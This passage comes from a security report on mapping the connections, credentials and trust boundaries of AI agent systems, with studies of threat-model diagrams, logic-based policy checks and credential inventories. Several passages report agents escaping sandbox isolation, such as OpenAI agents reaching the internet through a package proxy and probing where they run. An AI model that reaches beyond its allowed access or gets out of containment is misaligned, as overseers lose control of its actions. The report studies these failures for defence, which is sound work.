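| Data-flow diagram with STRIDE | Processes, stores, outside parties, data flows and changes of privilege | Credentials, and the mechanism that enforces each boundary |
| OWASP's agent guide | The application, agent, models, services and memory | Hosts, network paths and build pipelines as separate parts, although some of its threats involve them |
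| Trust map | Every part the agent can affect or learn from, with credentials and boundaries | What could go wrong inside each part, and how likely it is |

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) comes closer to a trust map. It lists seven boundaries for agent systems, including those between a runtime and its host and between an agent's memory and its future sessions, and notes that a single attack may cross several in sequence. A checklist of boundaries won't show that sequence, so Acme should draw the map first and then apply STRIDE to the parts on the marked routes.

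### Do diagrams help people find threats?

The best evidence that diagrams help comes from *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 24 master's students answered six security questions about each of two similar microservice applications. For one application they had only the source code and a short description, and for the other they also had a data-flow diagram. They scored an average of 6.75 out of 9 with the diagram and 4.79 without it, and took about the same time either way.

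The largest gain was on a question asking which services a given service connects to, where the average score doubled from 0.875 to 1.75 out of 2. With the diagram, students could follow the arrows instead of having to recognise three different programming techniques in the code. This result is encouraging for trust maps, which mostly record connections.

The diagrams also linked each item to the line of code that proved it. Students who used the links for most questions scored 315% higher on giving correct evidence than those who used them less. The students chose whether to use the links, so the difference may partly reflect more careful students using them more. Links take little effort to add, though, and Acme should put one beside every arrow. The diagrams could not show that somebody had looked for a protection and found none. On a trust map, "None" in the boundary column can record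 this, provided that whoever fills it in leaves the box blank when they haven't checked.

Drawing a correct diagram is easier than working out what could go wrong. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had students apply STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's system. In the main part of the study, 41 students in ten teams drew data-flow diagrams and then searched them for threats using Microsoft's catalogue. All ten teams drew correct diagrams, but the average team overlooked 39 threats and found 21 valid ones. Teams found an average of 1.8 valid threats per hour of searching, and spending longer didn't reliably help.

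The results varied a lot. One team missed only 2 threats but reported 15 that were wrong. In a third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with some security controls. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements instead of 14, and they found only 0.5 threats per hour and missed 69% of the threats. Four teams are too few to show that larger diagrams caused this, but the result is another reason to merge boxes.

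This supports the objection that a map gives false confidence. The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. The teams that rated the search for threats hardest tended to find the most. In another experiment, reported in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students a list of real and made-up threats to sort. The students considered data-flow diagrams more useful when they also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts, but having both didn't make them significantly better at telling real threats from false ones.

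The participants were students, most of them new to the methods. The publisher study had no group that worked without a diagram, so it shows that people with correct diagrams can be overconfident, but not that the diagrams make them so. Changing how analysts go through the diagram may not help much either. When Mbaka and Tuma had 45 students use STRIDE either element by element or connection by connection, they found no significant difference in speed or accuracy.

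The sensible response is to leave less to people's judgement. A program can search the map for every route to the chosen harms, but it can't find a route that depends on an arrow missing from the map. Acme can gauge how many arrows are missing by having two people map the same agent separately. If each finds ten connections that the other missed, there are probably more that neither found.

### Where the facts come from

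Maria and her colleagues can get most of the facts for the map from the systems themselves. A map drawn from memory would only show how they think the system works.

| Source | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and directory exports | Accounts, groups, roles and permissions | Passwords in files, open browser sessions and other companies' systems |
| Repository settings | Who can merge code, and which jobs can use which secrets | What the code in each job does |
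| Package manifests | The packages and versions a project asks for | What their setup scripts do, and anything that staff installed by hand |
| Network logs | Connections that machines have made | Connections that nobody has used yet, and requests that a proxy relays |
| Tests from inside the runtime | What the agent's code can do now | Anything the tester didn't try |

The first three sources give configured connections, which exist according to some setting. Logs give observed connections, which something has used. Tested connections are those somebody has deliberately tried, with a known result. It helps to record which kind of evidence supports each arrow, because each kind can be wrong in a different way.

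If a configured connection doesn't work, for example because a firewall elsewhere blocks it, the map only overstates what the agent can reach. Assuming that a configured block works is dangerous, because the map may then omit a route the agent can use. The environment that Irregular built for Anthropic was supposed to have no internet access, but it did, and one attempt to open a website from inside would have shown this.

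The connections you observe depend on when you look. Ngo gives the example of an administrator who logs in to one computer regularly and another only when needed. A week of logs could easily miss the arrow from the second computer to the administrator's credentials. Agents make the problem worse, because an agent that has never needed a connection may start using it the first time it gets stuck on a task.

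The most urgent finding is a connection that appears in the logs but not in any setting. In May, a team at OpenAI saw its agents on the internet when they should not have been. Such an observation proves that the map is incomplete, even if nobody yet knows what is missing.

Tests should run in the agent's own runtime and under its identity. An engineer's laptop has different network rules and credentials, so a refusal there proves little about what the agent can reach. Acme could also have an agent do the exploring, as AISI did when it told OpenClaw to find out where it was. Acme should run this exploration in a copy of the sandbox that holds no working credentials, and block every route it isn't testing.

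The map would be very useful to an intruder, which is a fair objection to making it, but intruders often manage without one. OpenAI's agents, for example, had no map of Hugging Face except what they discovered on the way. Ngo quotes a Microsoft security executive: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." Ngo also cites a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates in which hired testers fully compromised up to 82% of the networks they assessed.

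Acme should still restrict access to the map. Engineers would see it and update it in the source repository, but the bug-fixing agent reads that repository, so a separate one that no agent can open is better. The map should name credentials but never contain them, and the repository that holds the map needs its own box and arrows.

### Checking rules by logic

A cloud account can contain thousands of access rules, too many for anyone to read closely. Amazon's Zelkova checks them with logic. It translates an access policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows, and does the same for the limit that the policy is supposed to respect. A program called a solver then searches for a request that the policy allows and the limit forbids. If $P(r)$ means that the policy allows request $r$, and $L(r)$ means that the limit allows it, the question is whether

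$$\exists r:\ P(r) \wedge \neg L(r)$$

Suppose the limit is that only jobs naming the production environment may use Acme's cloud role. Acme's first trust rule accepted every job from the repository, so the solver would find a request that breaks the limit, such as one from a test job on the agent's branch. With the second rule, the solver would find none. That result would cover every possible request, including ones nobody thought to test.

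Amazon reported in 2022 that Zelkova's use had grown from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion within five years, so the method works at a very large scale. But it checks only the properties someone specifies. The second trust rule passes this check even if the agent can edit its workflow file to name the production environment, because that weakness is in GitHub's settings, not in the Amazon policy being checked.

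Tiros, also from Amazon, does something similar for networks. It reads a cloud network's settings and uses theorem-proving software to work out which machines can connect to which, without sending any traffic. It doesn't account for what the software on those machines does, and this limit matters even more for agents. On a network like OpenAI's, an analysis of the network settings could correctly find no path from the sandbox to the internet, because the route depended on the package proxy's software. Acme can get around this by adding each result to the map as an arrow, which the reach calculation then combines with the others.

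Researchers are developing ways to check the diagram itself. With *xDECAF* (2026), an open tool for data-flow diagrams, an analyst labels the parts of a diagram, writes rules about how data may flow, and gets a list of violations. The tool comes with more than 20 example diagrams with known violations, so other researchers can test their checkers on them. Its developers are also using language models to draft diagrams from written requirements. That would save time, but a trust map has to show the system as it exists, which may differ from what the requirements describe.

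Acharya and Gupta propose a formal model of MCP systems in which agents, servers and tools move between states and labels mark the trust boundaries they cross. A program could then check properties such as whether data stays confined and privileges stay within bounds, either before the system runs or while it is running. They calculate that their full design would cover 91% of the threats on their list, compared with at most 34% for any existing defence. The 91% is a theoretical figure from comparing the design with the list, so it doesn't predict how many real attacks the design would stop.

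### Keeping up with changes

Any map that people update by hand goes stale. OpenAI argues that establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough, because production environments change quickly. The causes of accidental gaps it lists include human error, changes by people who don't know that a system matters for security, and several seemingly unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks.

Acme could open a gap of the last kind with two reasonable changes. On Monday, a developer lets test jobs request identity tokens, so that they can upload their results to a storage service. The cloud role that controls production still refuses those tokens, because its trust rule accepts only jobs that name the production environment. On Thursday, a release fails, and an administrator fixes it by making the trust rule accept any job from the repository. If test jobs still had no tokens, this would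 not help the agent. Together, the two changes let the agent reach production from its own branch:

$$\text{cloud role} \leftarrow \text{test jobs can request tokens} \wedge \text{trust rule accepts any job}$$

A reviewer who looks at either change alone has no reason to object. Checking every pair of settings is impractical, since 100 settings make 4,950 pairs, and it would still miss routes that need three changes. But a program that recalculates the agent's reach after every change will find the new route on Thursday, whichever setting changed first. It should send someone the difference between the old reach and the new, because a list of three new parts is much easier to review than a whole map.

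Acme would have to export its settings every night and whenever someone changes a permission, a tool or a trust rule. Exports won't refresh the arrows that come from people's knowledge, such as the engineer's memory of the test database, so each of those needs an owner and a date after which the map shows it as unconfirmed.

Company directories are an example of what happens without this upkeep. According to Ngo, they drift away from good practice through administrators' configuration errors and careless sign-ins, even though drawing their attack graphs is now standard in the industry. Microsoft found that 88% of the companies affected by a cyberattack weren't following its recommended practices for Active Directory. Those companies aren't typical, since all of them had been attacked, but the figure suggests that having a good mapping tool isn't enough. Somebody also has to decide what to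 do about each route. Ngo's thesis includes a program that learns from an administrator's decisions about which connections can be removed and applies them to similar ones, so the administrator has fewer questions to answer.

OpenAI plans to go beyond recalculation and have AI agents continuously try to break its most important security rules. It has carried out the first assessments through its existing testing teams and describes the continuous version as under way. This testing complements a map well, because an agent that gets through has found a connection even if the map doesn't show it. An agent's failure to get through is much weaker evidence that no connection exists, for the reason Anderson gave about human testers. Each testing agent also needs a map of what it can reach, since it has the skill to break boundaries and instructions to try.

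All of this assumes Acme knows which agents it has. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, who runs the security company Orchid, describes an agent that prepares accounts for new employees. It connects to the personnel system, the login service, the help desk, payroll and several internal applications, each with its own token, key or borrowed account. The company approved the agent and the product used to build it, but its usual reviews don't cover the agent's accounts, and their permissions keep growing. Katmor recommends recording five things for each agent: its owner and purpose, its tools, its credentials, what it is authorized to do, and what it actually does.

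Katmor gives no figures for how common the problem is and has a commercial interest in it. Acme can estimate the size of its own problem by exporting every token and service account from its login service, code host and cloud provider, and asking who owns each one. The share that nobody claims is a rough measure of how much its maps are missing. Acme can then compare what each agent does with what the company approved, as Katmor also suggests, which may reveal agents that do more than their purpose requires.

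### Would strict isolation make the map unnecessary?

Cutting an agent off from everything is an excellent idea where possible, and it makes the map very short, but somebody still has to check that the agent is cut off. That check has to look beyond the sandbox itself, because OpenAI's July sandboxes had no direct internet access and agents still got out through the package proxy.

An isolated agent also has to hand over its work eventually. If Acme gave the bug-fixing agent an offline package store, no browser and no repository token, Maria would have to copy each fix out of the sandbox and save it to the repository herself. The build runner would then run the agent's code, under Maria's name:

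agent → sandbox → Maria → source repository → build runner

Isolation would have removed most of the arrows that let the agent act on its own. This arrow would remain as long as Acme used the agent's fixes, and Acme would still need to decide what the build runner can reach.
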